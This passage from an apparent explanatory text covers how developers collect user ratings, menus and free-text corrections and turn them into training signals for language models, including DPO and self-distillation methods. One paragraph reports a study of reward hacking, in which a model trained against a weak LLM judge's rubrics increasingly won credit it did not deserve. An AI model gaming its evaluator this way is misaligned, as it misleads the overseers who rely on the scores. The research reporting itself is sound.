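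Developers now combine rubrics with other checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that has several models propose criteria, merges their lists, and uses a program to check anything with an exact answer, such as a time. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can help even when the final answer can be checked, for example by penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

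### When finer feedback did worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected aspect scores to improve reward models for image generation, especially when there were few examples. They started with about 5,000 generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people, and averaged the ratings to get an overall score. AI models scored each image on twelve aspects. Eight described the image itself, such as how distorted, bright or funny it was, and four described how well it matched the nouns, verbs, adjectives and relations in the prompt.

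A coarse reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. A fine-grained model first predicted a score for each aspect, then combined these in a weighted sum into the overall score. With the same number of images, the coarse model predicted people's judgements better. If each aspect score costs as much to collect as an overall score, the coarse model was also better for any given budget.

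Its advantage didn't carry over to choosing new images. When people compared the images each reward model scored highest, they preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. Asking about separate aspects helped little. People were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6% of cases. Judging all eight image qualities took an average of 186 seconds in total, compared with 53 seconds for an overall preference.

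The coarse model probably predicted better partly because the fine-grained model computed its final score from the twelve aspects alone. If people liked an image for its composition, and none of the aspects reflected composition, that preference couldn't affect the score. Collins and colleagues also suggest that the AI's aspect scores may not have matched what people saw, and that a weighted sum may have been too simple. They also note that the ratings mixed judgements of images for phone backgrounds, T-shirts and slides, where people may want different things.

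To separate these explanations, the researchers built an artificial overall score that depended on exactly three aspects of an image: how photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic it was. A reward model trained on those three aspects now beat the coarse one. Adding the other five image qualities made little difference, but training on those five alone made the predictions much worse. Aspect scores can therefore help when they cover what people care about. However, this test favoured aspect scores because the AI's scores were correct by definition.

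This helps explain why Wu and colleagues got a different result. Their error types were designed for the task, and people marked the errors in the text. A developer who isn't sure they have the right aspects should also keep the overall rating, because it still reflects flaws that none of the aspects cover.

### A five-item menu for the contract summary

Suppose a thumbs-down on the contract summary opens a menu with five reasons: "factually wrong", "missing something important", "too long", "didn't follow my instructions" and "other".

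| What bothered the user | What the user might tick | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days instead of 60 | Factually wrong | Which statement is wrong, and what is right |
| Six sentences instead of three | Too long, or didn't follow my instructions | Whether a five-sentence summary would have been fine |
| The flattery | Other | What the problem was |

With the rates assumed earlier, the wrong figure alone would dissatisfy 30% of users, the length 10% and the flattery 5%. If each dissatisfied user ticks only the most serious flaw that bothered them, in that order, 75% of the ticks will be for the figure, 17% for the length and 8% for the flattery. This is much more informative than a thumbs-down alone. But two menu items accurately describe the length problem, and if users split evenly between them, each gets about 9% of the ticks and looks as minor as "other".

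A single tick also leaves out any lesser flaws. The length caused 25% of the thumbs-downs and the flattery 12%, but both flaws were more common than the menu data suggest. Letting users tick several items would help, if they took the time to do it. Wu and colleagues' instructions had a similar effect, because workers who found a span irrelevant didn't check whether it was also false. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked spans, but that figure excludes any false statements in irrelevant text.

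Highlighting makes up for some of this. A user who highlights "30 days" and ticks "factually wrong" has shown where the error is and what kind it is, and a model with the contract in its input can probably find the right figure. Highlighting the compliment would show a developer a flaw that wasn't on the menu. But users can't highlight something the summary leaves out. If it omits a termination fee, they can only mark the fee in the contract, so Wu and colleagues had workers mark missing information in the source passages.

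Raters can use a menu to record only the flaws its author thought of. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic checklist for all prompts worked less well than a rubric for each, because it missed what particular prompts required. Even a separate rubric for each prompt can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, using rubrics that mostly rewarded responses for including things. When a weak LLM judge checked responses against the rubrics, the model increasingly got credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

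A more accurate judge kept that share between 15% and 21%, but it couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. Strong judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model, while those without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A menu that listed only omissions would probably have the same effect on contract summaries.

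Developers can reduce the problem by writing the menu after reading what users say in their own words. Gan and colleagues, for example, drew their 25 categories of complaint about voice assistants from people's written explanations. In experiments on FITS, training on a menu of failure types worked better than training on either ratings or free text. But menus go out of date as models change. "Nonsensical" and "off topic" suited BlenderBot 3 but would be little use for describing a fluent summary with one wrong number.

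Users can tick "other" when no reason on the menu fits, but the tick shows only that their reason is missing from the list. The developer can learn what the reason was, such as too many compliments, only if there is a text box next to the option and the user types something like "stop flattering me".

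## Collecting free-text corrections and reading them

A text box is easy to add, but most people who run into a problem won't describe it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite 100 annotated conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which it made 48 errors and users gave feedback only 11 times. In the newer conversations they read themselves, they counted 92 pieces of negative feedback in 223 conversations, about 41 per 100. They suggest that users now expect more of chat models and talk to them more naturally. Different people annotated the two collections, though, so part of the rise may come from differences in how the annotators counted feedback.

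Some users stay silent because they don't notice the error. Others notice it but don't want to stop working, can't say what the right answer would have been, or don't expect a comment to change anything. A developer can reduce most of these obstacles by choosing when to ask, whom to ask and what to ask for.

### When to ask, and whom

Every request for a comment interrupts someone, so it makes sense to ask the people most likely to have something to report. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Hancock and colleagues that a chatbot should estimate the user's satisfaction and ask for feedback only when the estimate is low. In a product with thumbs buttons, a thumbs-down is an obvious trigger for the request.

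This rule misses people who get a bad response but don't press thumbs-down. A user who likes the contract summary but hasn't read the contract will never see the comment box, and neither will someone who noticed the wrong date and moved on without rating. A developer should therefore also ask a small random sample of all users, regardless of rating, and keep their comments separate from the rest. If the product is large, the developer can ask only one in ten of the users who press thumbs-down, selected at random, which bothers fewer people and still gives each of them the same chance of being asked.

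Right after a response, users remember what annoyed them but may not have checked anything. They can judge length and tone at once, but may discover that a letter gives the wrong notice period only after they send it and the landlord objects. For documents that people act on, asking for feedback again a day later might catch errors that the first request can't. A developer can test this by randomly varying the delay.

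Users may not know whether the notice period is right, so a developer has to ask someone to read both the summary and the contract.

### How to word the question

Borges and colleagues cite a 1996 review of research on human learning, which found that feedback made performance worse in 38% of the cases it analyzed. They also describe a 1989 account in which useful feedback identifies the performance to aim for, compares the actual performance with it, and leads to steps that close the gap.

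That account concerns people, but a form can apply it by asking users what they wanted, how the response differed from that, and what the response should have said or done instead. A form that asks only "What went wrong?" covers the second question, and users may answer it as vaguely as "everything". If there is room for only one question, the third is probably best, because an answer such as "60 days, not 30" makes the other two unnecessary.

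Many users can't answer the third question because they don't know the right answer. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019) describes a system for searching emails and biographical facts that avoided this problem. A semantic parser turned each question from ordinary English into a formal query, which the system then translated back into English for the user to check. Someone who had asked about events before a certain date could point out that the system had looked for events after it, even without knowing what the events were.

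A summarizer could do the same by including its interpretation of the request, such as "a full overview of the contract," in its output. The user would reply, "No, three sentences." This wouldn't expose the wrong notice period, because that error was factual and didn't come from misinterpreting the request.

A leading question can create complaints. If a form asks "Was the summary too long?", some users who hadn't minded the length will agree that it was. It's safer to put the open question first and any menu of reasons after it. The form could also ask whether the user checked the rest of the response, which would help a developer interpret a comment such as "the rest is fine".

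People also need a reason to reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest letting feedback take effect during the conversation, so that the user benefits from giving it. For example, a form could offer to rewrite the summary once the user has explained the problem.

### What to store with each comment

A comment such as "no, 60" can't be understood without the response it answers. For each comment, a developer needs at least the prompt, the response and any rating. The prompt has to include any attached document, or nobody can check a claim about, for example, clause 14 of that document.

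The earlier conversation is also worth keeping, because a reader can't recognize a repeated request without seeing the first one, and the comment may be about something earlier. Liu and colleagues treated each piece of feedback as a reaction to the latest response. They list this as a limitation because users sometimes want to revise an earlier response.

Three other details are easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later: which version of the model wrote the response, the exact question the user saw, and whether the product picked that user at random. The rating should stay in its own field even when the comment seems to make it redundant, because a correction alone doesn't show how much the error mattered.

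### Comments nobody asked for

Users also leave comments in their next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort this naturally occurring feedback into five categories, based partly on what a developer can do with it. The counts in the table come from the 101 instances they found by hand, and the examples apply the categories to the contract summary.

| What the user does | Example | Instances | Possible use in training |
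|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Summarize the contract in three sentences." | 37 | Treat the second response as better than the first |
| Asks for clarification | "Does that apply to both parties?" | 24 | Treat the response as incomplete, but not as a failure |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "It's 60 days, not 30." | 18 | Use the correction to write a better response |
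| Points out an error without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 | Make the response less likely |
| Praises the response | "Thanks, that's perfect." | 9 | Make the response more likely |

The first use depends on the second response actually being better. If the model again writes six sentences, it can't learn anything about length from the pair.

Feedback is hard to distinguish from an ordinary next request. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The 75 from LMSYS were the ones where Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and the 34 from WildChat were chosen at random. Of the 34 WildChat users, 30 gave feedback in their second message, whereas only 77 of the 223 conversations in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample contained any feedback.

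WildChat users bring longer and more complicated tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from what Liu and colleagues counted as feedback. They treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the plot. Two of the researchers separately annotated about half of the conversations. They agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.70), but less well on its category (0.60).

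### Finding feedback automatically

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so both groups used a language model to find feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open model, a description of the five categories and asked it to copy out each passage of feedback with its category. In the conversations they had already annotated, it marked 134 passages, 58 of which were really feedback, so its precision was 43%. It found about 58% of the real feedback, a measure called recall, and chose the right category for only 38 of the 58 passages.

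Some of the mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the model worked, received a general answer, and then asked whether it could run on a home computer. Mixtral marked the second question as a request for clarification, while the researchers had considered it a new question.

The categories were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked for any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral marked 693 passages, and none matched the hand-labelled ones. It often picked the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it comes before the response. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of the passages it marked.

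With the original instructions, Mixtral found 173,859 pieces of feedback in LMSYS. Anyone who knows the error rates can estimate how many there really are:

true number ≈ number marked × precision / recall.

If the rates from the small sample held for the whole collection, about 75,000 of the marked passages were real feedback, and the collection contained roughly 129,000 pieces of feedback. These figures are only rough guesses because the sample is so small.

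Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and added worked examples to the instructions. They tested it on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, and on every user message after the first in full conversations.

| What the model had to decide | Accuracy on short excerpts | Accuracy on full conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or no feedback | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Positive, negative or no feedback | 60.2% | 55.4% |
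| Positive, one of four negative kinds, or no feedback | 47.4% | 49.0% |

With Don-Yehiya and colleagues' instructions, the same model reached only 22.3% on the fine categories in full conversations. The examples more than doubled its accuracy, but it was still wrong about half the time. In the yes-or-no task on full conversations, its recall was 36%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback.

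The yes-or-no accuracy of 41.6% is odd because it is lower than the fine-category accuracy. A model that picks the right fine category has also correctly decided whether there was feedback, so the figures probably come from separate runs. More than half of the messages contained feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have scored above 41.6%. These results are therefore a poor guide to what automatic detection can achieve, but they are a good reason to check a detector before trusting it.

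Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and probably detect feedback better. But people disagree about the categories, which limits how well any model can match their labels. A developer can check how well a model detects feedback in a particular product by labelling a few hundred messages by hand and comparing the model's labels with those.

### What training on it achieved

Although the feedback extracted with Mixtral was noisy, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to train three pretrained models to imitate 8,448 responses that users had apparently praised. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of responses for each model without knowing which model had produced each response. The trained versions won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time, in order of size from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters.

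This standard is easy to meet, because almost any set of reasonable conversations would teach a pretrained model to answer questions more reliably. To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen responses.

| Judge | Wins after training on praised responses | Wins after training on random responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 75% |
| First reward model | 70% | 64% |
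| Second reward model | 72% | 68% |

All win rates are measured against the same pretrained model. Training on praised responses gave better results than training on random ones with every judge, but random responses were enough to produce most of the gain. The researchers then trained the model further with KTO, using complaints as well as praise. GPT-4 preferred the result to the pretrained model 79% of the time, only one percentage point more than before KTO.

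Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they also used KTO to promote praised responses and suppress criticized ones. Vicuna-7B, which already had chat training, scored 26.0 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. Training on feedback from LMSYS lowered this to 21.3, and feedback from WildChat lowered it to 24.3. A pretrained Mistral model mostly improved, which fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from learning to hold a conversation. These experiments used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The researchers also tried using its content, again with mixed results.

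### Mistakes in what people write

Even a detector that found every comment would pass along the users' own mistakes. Labutov and colleagues made an early measurement of these mistakes. They knew the correct query for every question in their dataset, so they could check the feedback. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each question with the system's interpretation and wrote what they would say to correct a misunderstanding. The workers also counted the corrections in each comment they wrote.

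Workers corrected an interpretation that was already right in about 4% of the 4,321 comments and accepted a wrong one in about 1%. They missed more errors when the query was complex, while the share of needless corrections stayed roughly the same.

Both figures are shares of all comments, so they are smaller than the error rates a developer would care about. For example, if only a fifth of the interpretations had been correct, needless corrections in 4% of all comments would mean that workers had faulted one in five correct interpretations. Some of these complaints may have been reasonable, because the workers judged a computer-generated English translation of the query, which could sound wrong even when the query was right.

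Real users of a chat model probably miss more than 1%. The workers were paid to compare two short sentences and had everything they needed in front of them, while a user has to open the contract and find the clause to catch the wrong notice period. A user can also be confidently wrong. For example, someone looking at last year's contract might "correct" a summary that accurately gives the period in this year's.

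Other comments are accurate but express a preference rather than report an error. A user who writes "put the dates first" may be pointing out a flaw in the summary or just following a personal habit, and a model trained on the comment would rearrange everyone's summaries. Separating general corrections from personal preferences takes further work, but people reading the comments can at least mark those that state a preference.

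A single comment can also contain both approval and a correction. In an example from Labutov and colleagues, the user's reply to the system's interpretation begins with "Yes, but" and then asks for a count that the system had left out. Software that looked only for approving words would classify this reply as praise.

A developer can reduce these problems by reading in stages. The first reader goes through perhaps 50 comments without preset categories, then drafts categories from what users wrote. Two people then separately label the same larger sample, allowing more than one category per comment, and compare their labels. They record what the user claimed in one column and whether the claim was true in another. If a user wrote "It's 60 days, not 30", for example, someone checks the contract before adding the correction to a training set.

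### Reviewers who must give reasons

Companies can also pay people to write the explanations that users leave out. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the responses. According to internal documents, the contractors steered ChatGPT away from sycophancy and from presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

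The French technology site Clubic relayed details of the procedure. The reviewer reads the prompt and sums up in one sentence what the user wanted. The reviewer then compares four responses and must note at least three things that do or don't match the behavior OpenAI wants. Each response gets a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

Four responses with different scores yield six preference comparisons, so this format can provide training data for a standard reward model as well as a list of reasons. The reasons also show whether two reviewers who gave a response the same score objected to the same thing.

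The model isn't flattering the reviewers, so they have less reason than users to reward flattery. But they may miss factual errors. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they flag only obvious ones. A reviewer on this project could easily overlook the wrong notice period, so the developer also needs users' corrections.

Paid feedback has its own faults. Tom's Hardware reports that one reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A shift in scores may therefore reflect a new rule instead of a better model, so a developer should store the guideline version with each review.

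Some contractors use AI to do their work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a later 404 Media report in which two contractors said that people had lost their places on OpenAI projects for using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These few accounts don't show how common these practices are. But a written reason is now weaker evidence that a person read the response, because a language model can produce three plausible observations in seconds.

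Human review can also compromise users' privacy. Cox reports that contractors don't see usernames and that OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users know people are reading them. A comment form can at least state who will read the comment and the attached conversation.

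### Combining ratings with comments

Counting ratings and reading comments suit different tasks, and the sample sizes show why. Suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-downs among ratings from 5.0% to 5.5%. By the formula used earlier to test the flaws in the contract summary, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945) / 0.005² ≈ 31,200

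ratings for each version. If users rate 1% of responses, that means showing about 3.1 million responses per version. A computer can count the ratings, but nobody could read that many conversations to see whether users had become slightly less happy.

To find out what dissatisfied users are complaining about, the developer needs far fewer people. If n randomly chosen comments show that a cause has a share s of the complaints, the 95% margin of error is about

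1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n).

If 20% of 400 sampled comments describe a particular problem, the margin of error is 3.9 points. That margin is the same whether the product has ten thousand dissatisfied users or ten million. Reading the comments at two minutes each takes about 13 hours.

The same traffic can supply both ratings and written comments. At a thumbs-down rate of 5.0%, the 31,200 ratings include 1,560 thumbs-downs. If the product asks all of those users for a reason and a quarter reply, the developer has 390 comments.

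Ratings and comments together can suggest what caused the rise. If 20% of the comments on the old version are about length, then length accounts for 1.0 thumbs-down per 100 ratings. If the update made the responses longer and this alone caused the rise, length would account for 1.5 per 100 with the new version, or 27% of its thumbs-downs. With 400 comments on each version, the developer has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the shift from 20% to 27%. About 530 comments on each would raise that chance to 80%.

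These calculations give each comment a single cause and assume that the people who comment have the same complaints as those who don't. The second assumption is the more dangerous one. Suppose wrong figures cause 20% of thumbs-downs. People who spot a wrong figure have something definite to report, so 30% of them write a comment, compared with 10% of other dissatisfied users. The share of comments about wrong figures is then

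(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 43%.

The developer would think wrong figures were more than twice as common a cause as they are. Reading 4,000 comments instead of 400 would shrink the margin of error around 43% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 20%. Comparing two versions is safer, provided the update doesn't change who comments. A real increase from 20% to 27% would appear as an increase from 43% to 53%, which is too large but in the right direction.

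To correct the estimate, the developer has to hear from some of the dissatisfied users who didn't comment, perhaps by offering a random sample of them a small payment for an explanation. In this example, 16% of these users would say the problem was a wrong figure. Since only 14% of dissatisfied users commented, the share among all dissatisfied users is 0.14 × 43% + 0.86 × 16% ≈ 20%. Some people will turn down the payment, and their reasons will remain unknown.

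## Turning corrections into training

A person can act on a comment like "stop flattering me" straight away, but the standard training methods need a score, a rating or a comparison. Training a model to imitate the text of the comment would only teach it to write complaints.

The next user will submit a different contract without a correction, so the developer needs an example of what the model should write from the prompt alone. The correction specifies about one token of a 300-token summary, and training methods differ mostly in where they get the other tokens.

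Leaving the comment in the conversation and rewarding the model as usual mostly doesn't teach it to do better without comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem twice, with a critique in between, and rewarded both attempts. The model learned to use critiques, but in most tests they made little difference to its first attempts. On the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, its first-attempt accuracy reached 0.352, compared with 0.373 for a model trained on single attempts without critiques. The model trained with critiques did far better on another puzzle, Binary Matrix (0.950 against 0.125).

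### Early methods: predicting comments and imitating revisions

Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot in 2019 that asked for feedback when it estimated that the user was dissatisfied. They also trained it to predict this feedback, as an extra task alongside ordinary conversation, and this improved its replies. A summarizer trained this way would learn to predict corrections such as "It's 60 days, not 30." To do that well, it would have to detect what was wrong with the summary, which may help it write the next one. But the training rewards only good predictions, so any improvement in the summaries is a side effect.

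Scheurer and colleagues took a more direct route in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and a larger follow-up in 2023. A person comments on a response, and the model writes several revisions with the comment in its input. The developer picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, y′, and trains the model to maximise

log π(y′ | x).

The comment helped produce y′ but doesn't appear in this formula, so the model learns to write the improved response from the prompt x alone.

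JUICER (2022) used a limited number of free-text corrections to improve many replies that nobody had commented on. It used binary ratings to train a classifier that finds bad replies among unrated ones, and free-text feedback to train a second model that rewrites bad replies. The rewritten replies then became training data for the chatbot.

Imitation can also reinforce flaws that the user didn't correct. If the model follows "It's 60 days, not 30; the rest is fine" exactly, its revised contract summary has the right number of days but keeps the six sentences and the flattery. Training on that revision makes all three more likely.

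Hübotter and colleagues tested this kind of imitation as a baseline on programming problems. An 8-billion-parameter model that imitated its own successful revisions solved 42.7% of the problems, compared with 41.2% after training on rewards alone. Its score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 13.7 to 8.9, a bigger drop than reward training caused. Song and colleagues also found that imitation did worse than their own method, and they point out that it makes no use of failed revisions.

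### Building pairs from comments

A developer can also keep the criticized response and use it as the worse half of a preference comparison. Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset from conversations with ChatGPT in this way:

1. GPT-4 finds messages in which users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It summarizes what the user seems to want, such as concise and direct answers.
3. The response that drew the complaint becomes the worse half of a pair.
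4. GPT-4 answers the same prompt again, with the summary of the user's preferences as an instruction. This answer becomes the better half.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to keep its answers safe, because some users' preferences were harmful. The process produced 20,281 pairs.

The second step can lose the correction. GPT-4 might reduce "It's 60 days, not 30" to "the user wants accurate dates", and the new summary would be right only if GPT-4 found the clause on its own. The two responses in a pair can also come from different models, so training may pass on GPT-4's general style along with what the user asked for.

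To avoid that, Shi and colleagues made other versions in which the model in training writes both responses in each pair. In a check of 500 samples, however, about half of the smaller models' preferred responses matched the users' preferences, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's. The researchers discarded the smaller models' mismatched pairs, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 for each model. An LLM judge made this check using the same summaries that had guided the writing, so it couldn't detect when a summary got the user's preferences wrong.

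In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) skipped the summary at this step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a response together with the user's follow-up message, asked it to revise the response, and paired the revision with the original. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, then trained the model with DPO. Their version of DPO adds to the prompt a persona, which is a short description of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. Otherwise they use the standard DPO loss, which depends on the change in the better response's log-probability since training began, minus the same change for the worse response.

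This loss can target an error precisely, even if nobody marked where it was. Suppose the revised contract summary differs from the original only in saying "60" instead of "30". Each d is a sum over tokens, and the tokens before the number contribute the same amount to both sums, so they cancel. The tokens after it nearly cancel, because the text before them differs by only one word. Almost the whole update therefore falls on the number. The flattery is in both summaries, so training neither encourages nor discourages it much.

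When a model revises a response to follow a correction, it usually changes more than the correction requires. If it also rephrases four sentences, training on the original and revised responses as a preference pair favors the new phrasing as well as the fix. Developers who build pairs from corrections should therefore ask the model for the smallest edit that fixes the problem.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side of each conversation. Some users' comments may therefore describe flaws that the reconstructed response doesn't have.

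For mathematics, simulated users pointed to a faulty step without correcting it, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on 10,000 faulty solutions with such comments raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The model could evidently learn from the location of an error alone, as in the theoretical example of the hidden solution. But the simulated users relied on human step labels to locate errors, and real users would be less reliable.

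### Self-distillation

Revisions and pairs both require a second response. Self-distillation can do without one, because it gets its training target from the way a comment changes the model's own probabilities:

1. The model answers the prompt x with a response y.
2. The user comments on it. Call the comment f.
3. The developer puts x and f into the model's input and runs it over y again. The model writes nothing new, but at each position it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the comment.
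4. Training shifts the model's probabilities without the comment towards its probabilities with the comment.

The model with the comment in its input is called the self-teacher. The loss to minimise is

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where the dot stands for all possible next tokens. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore comments.

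Suppose the contract summary has reached the words "The notice period is". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Without the comment | With "It's 60 days, not 30" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 2% | −3.4 |
| 60 | 30% | 95% | +1.2 |
| Anything else | 10% | 3% | −1.2 |

The last column is the log of the second probability divided by the first. It serves as the advantage in an ordinary policy gradient update:

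Aₜ = ln [π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

Where the comment doesn't change the probability, the advantage is 0. Self-distillation can also raise the probability of "60", which the model didn't write. A thumbs-down lowers the probability of "30" but doesn't indicate what should replace it.

Hübotter and colleagues called their version self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on the model's answer is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer, its probabilities change sharply at the part of the code that sets the end of the range and hardly at all elsewhere, even though the feedback didn't specify which part was responsible.

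On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the feedback was error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems after SDPO and 41.2% after GRPO, which used only the pass-or-fail result. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Its extra step, rereading each answer, adds little time because rereading an answer is much faster than writing one.

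To separate two possible reasons for the gain, the researchers then averaged SDPO's advantages over each response, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. Accuracy fell but stayed well above GRPO's. The feedback therefore helped both by producing a better overall assessment of each response and by showing which tokens to change.

They also varied what the self-teacher saw.

| In the self-teacher's input | Accuracy after training |
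|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Adding the attempt under review lowered accuracy, because it made the self-teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

SDPO can outperform GRPO without text feedback. In tests on science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a score, so the researchers showed the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question instead of text feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from making better use of ratings.

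SDPO's benefit also depends on how well the model interprets feedback, because self-distillation has nothing useful to transfer if the model can't use a correction during a conversation. The gains over GRPO were large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Learning from the user's next message

Error messages are accurate and always concern the attempt that caused them, but users' messages are often neither accurate nor about the model's previous response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* still applies SDPO to them, using the user's next message as the comment. The self-teacher's prompt labels it as a future message from the user and instructs the model to use it as a guide.

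In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With that message in its input, the model can keep "YES" and assign less probability to the words after it.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which gave them about 50,000 responses that were followed by another message. The table shows two of the models.

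| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Most of these changes are small, and the one model with a large gain got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. But the method had unpromising data to learn from. Older OpenAI models had written the responses, and users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those responses, its AlpacaEval score dropped from 37.9 to 18.9. The users' next messages must account for the difference between that score and the method's 46.1.

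A user's next message is often unrelated to the previous response. The researchers looked at twelve such cases, including one in which a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4. The advantages stayed close to zero, so these messages hardly affected training. In a larger test, the researchers replaced WildFeedback with randomly chosen conversations. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but slipped to 13.4 on mathematics and coding. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore helps, but the method doesn't depend on it.

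The researchers also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the satisfaction of the user who wrote the message, even when a developer wouldn't want to encourage what satisfies that user. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model toward harmful behavior. A user's mistakes can also affect training. For example, "The rest is fine" may lead the self-teacher to assign more probability to the fourth, fifth and sixth sentences of the contract summary, even if they contain errors the user missed.

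### Combining critiques with rewards

Song and colleagues keep a reward as a check on the feedback. They call the general approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) and propose two versions. Their form of self-distillation has the model write a second attempt after reading a critique of its first. It then trains the model to produce that second attempt from the original prompt, using the update

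average of A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀).

Here x₀ is the prompt, y₀ a first attempt, y₁ a second attempt and R the reward. Setting A to 1 for good revisions and 0 for bad ones gives the imitation method of Scheurer and colleagues. The formula above instead gives a failed revision a negative A, so training makes it less likely.

The choice of average affects whether the model learns from its revisions. Suppose the model writes eight summaries of the contract, two with the right date, and all eight revisions have the right date after the critique. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions would give each of them an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

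Strictly, the update should also weight each revision by the probability that the model would write it without the critique, divided by the probability that it would write it with the critique. Song and colleagues leave this weight out because it varies widely. If each token in a 300-token revision is 3% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. Leaving it out introduces a bias but made training more stable and the results better.

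The other version of RLTF revives Hancock and colleagues' idea. Alongside ordinary reward training on both attempts, the model learns to predict the critique c by minimising

−log π(c | x₀, y₀).

For the contract summary, the model would learn to predict the correction "It's 60 days, not 30" after its own answer of "30 days." Predicting critiques gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails and the reward doesn't help. After training, the model can also criticize and revise its own answers without anyone's comments.

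The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All figures in the table are for first attempts without a critique. MATH500 and AIME24 are mathematics benchmarks, and the training problems for both came from a collection called DAPO. LitBench scores stories from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
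| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
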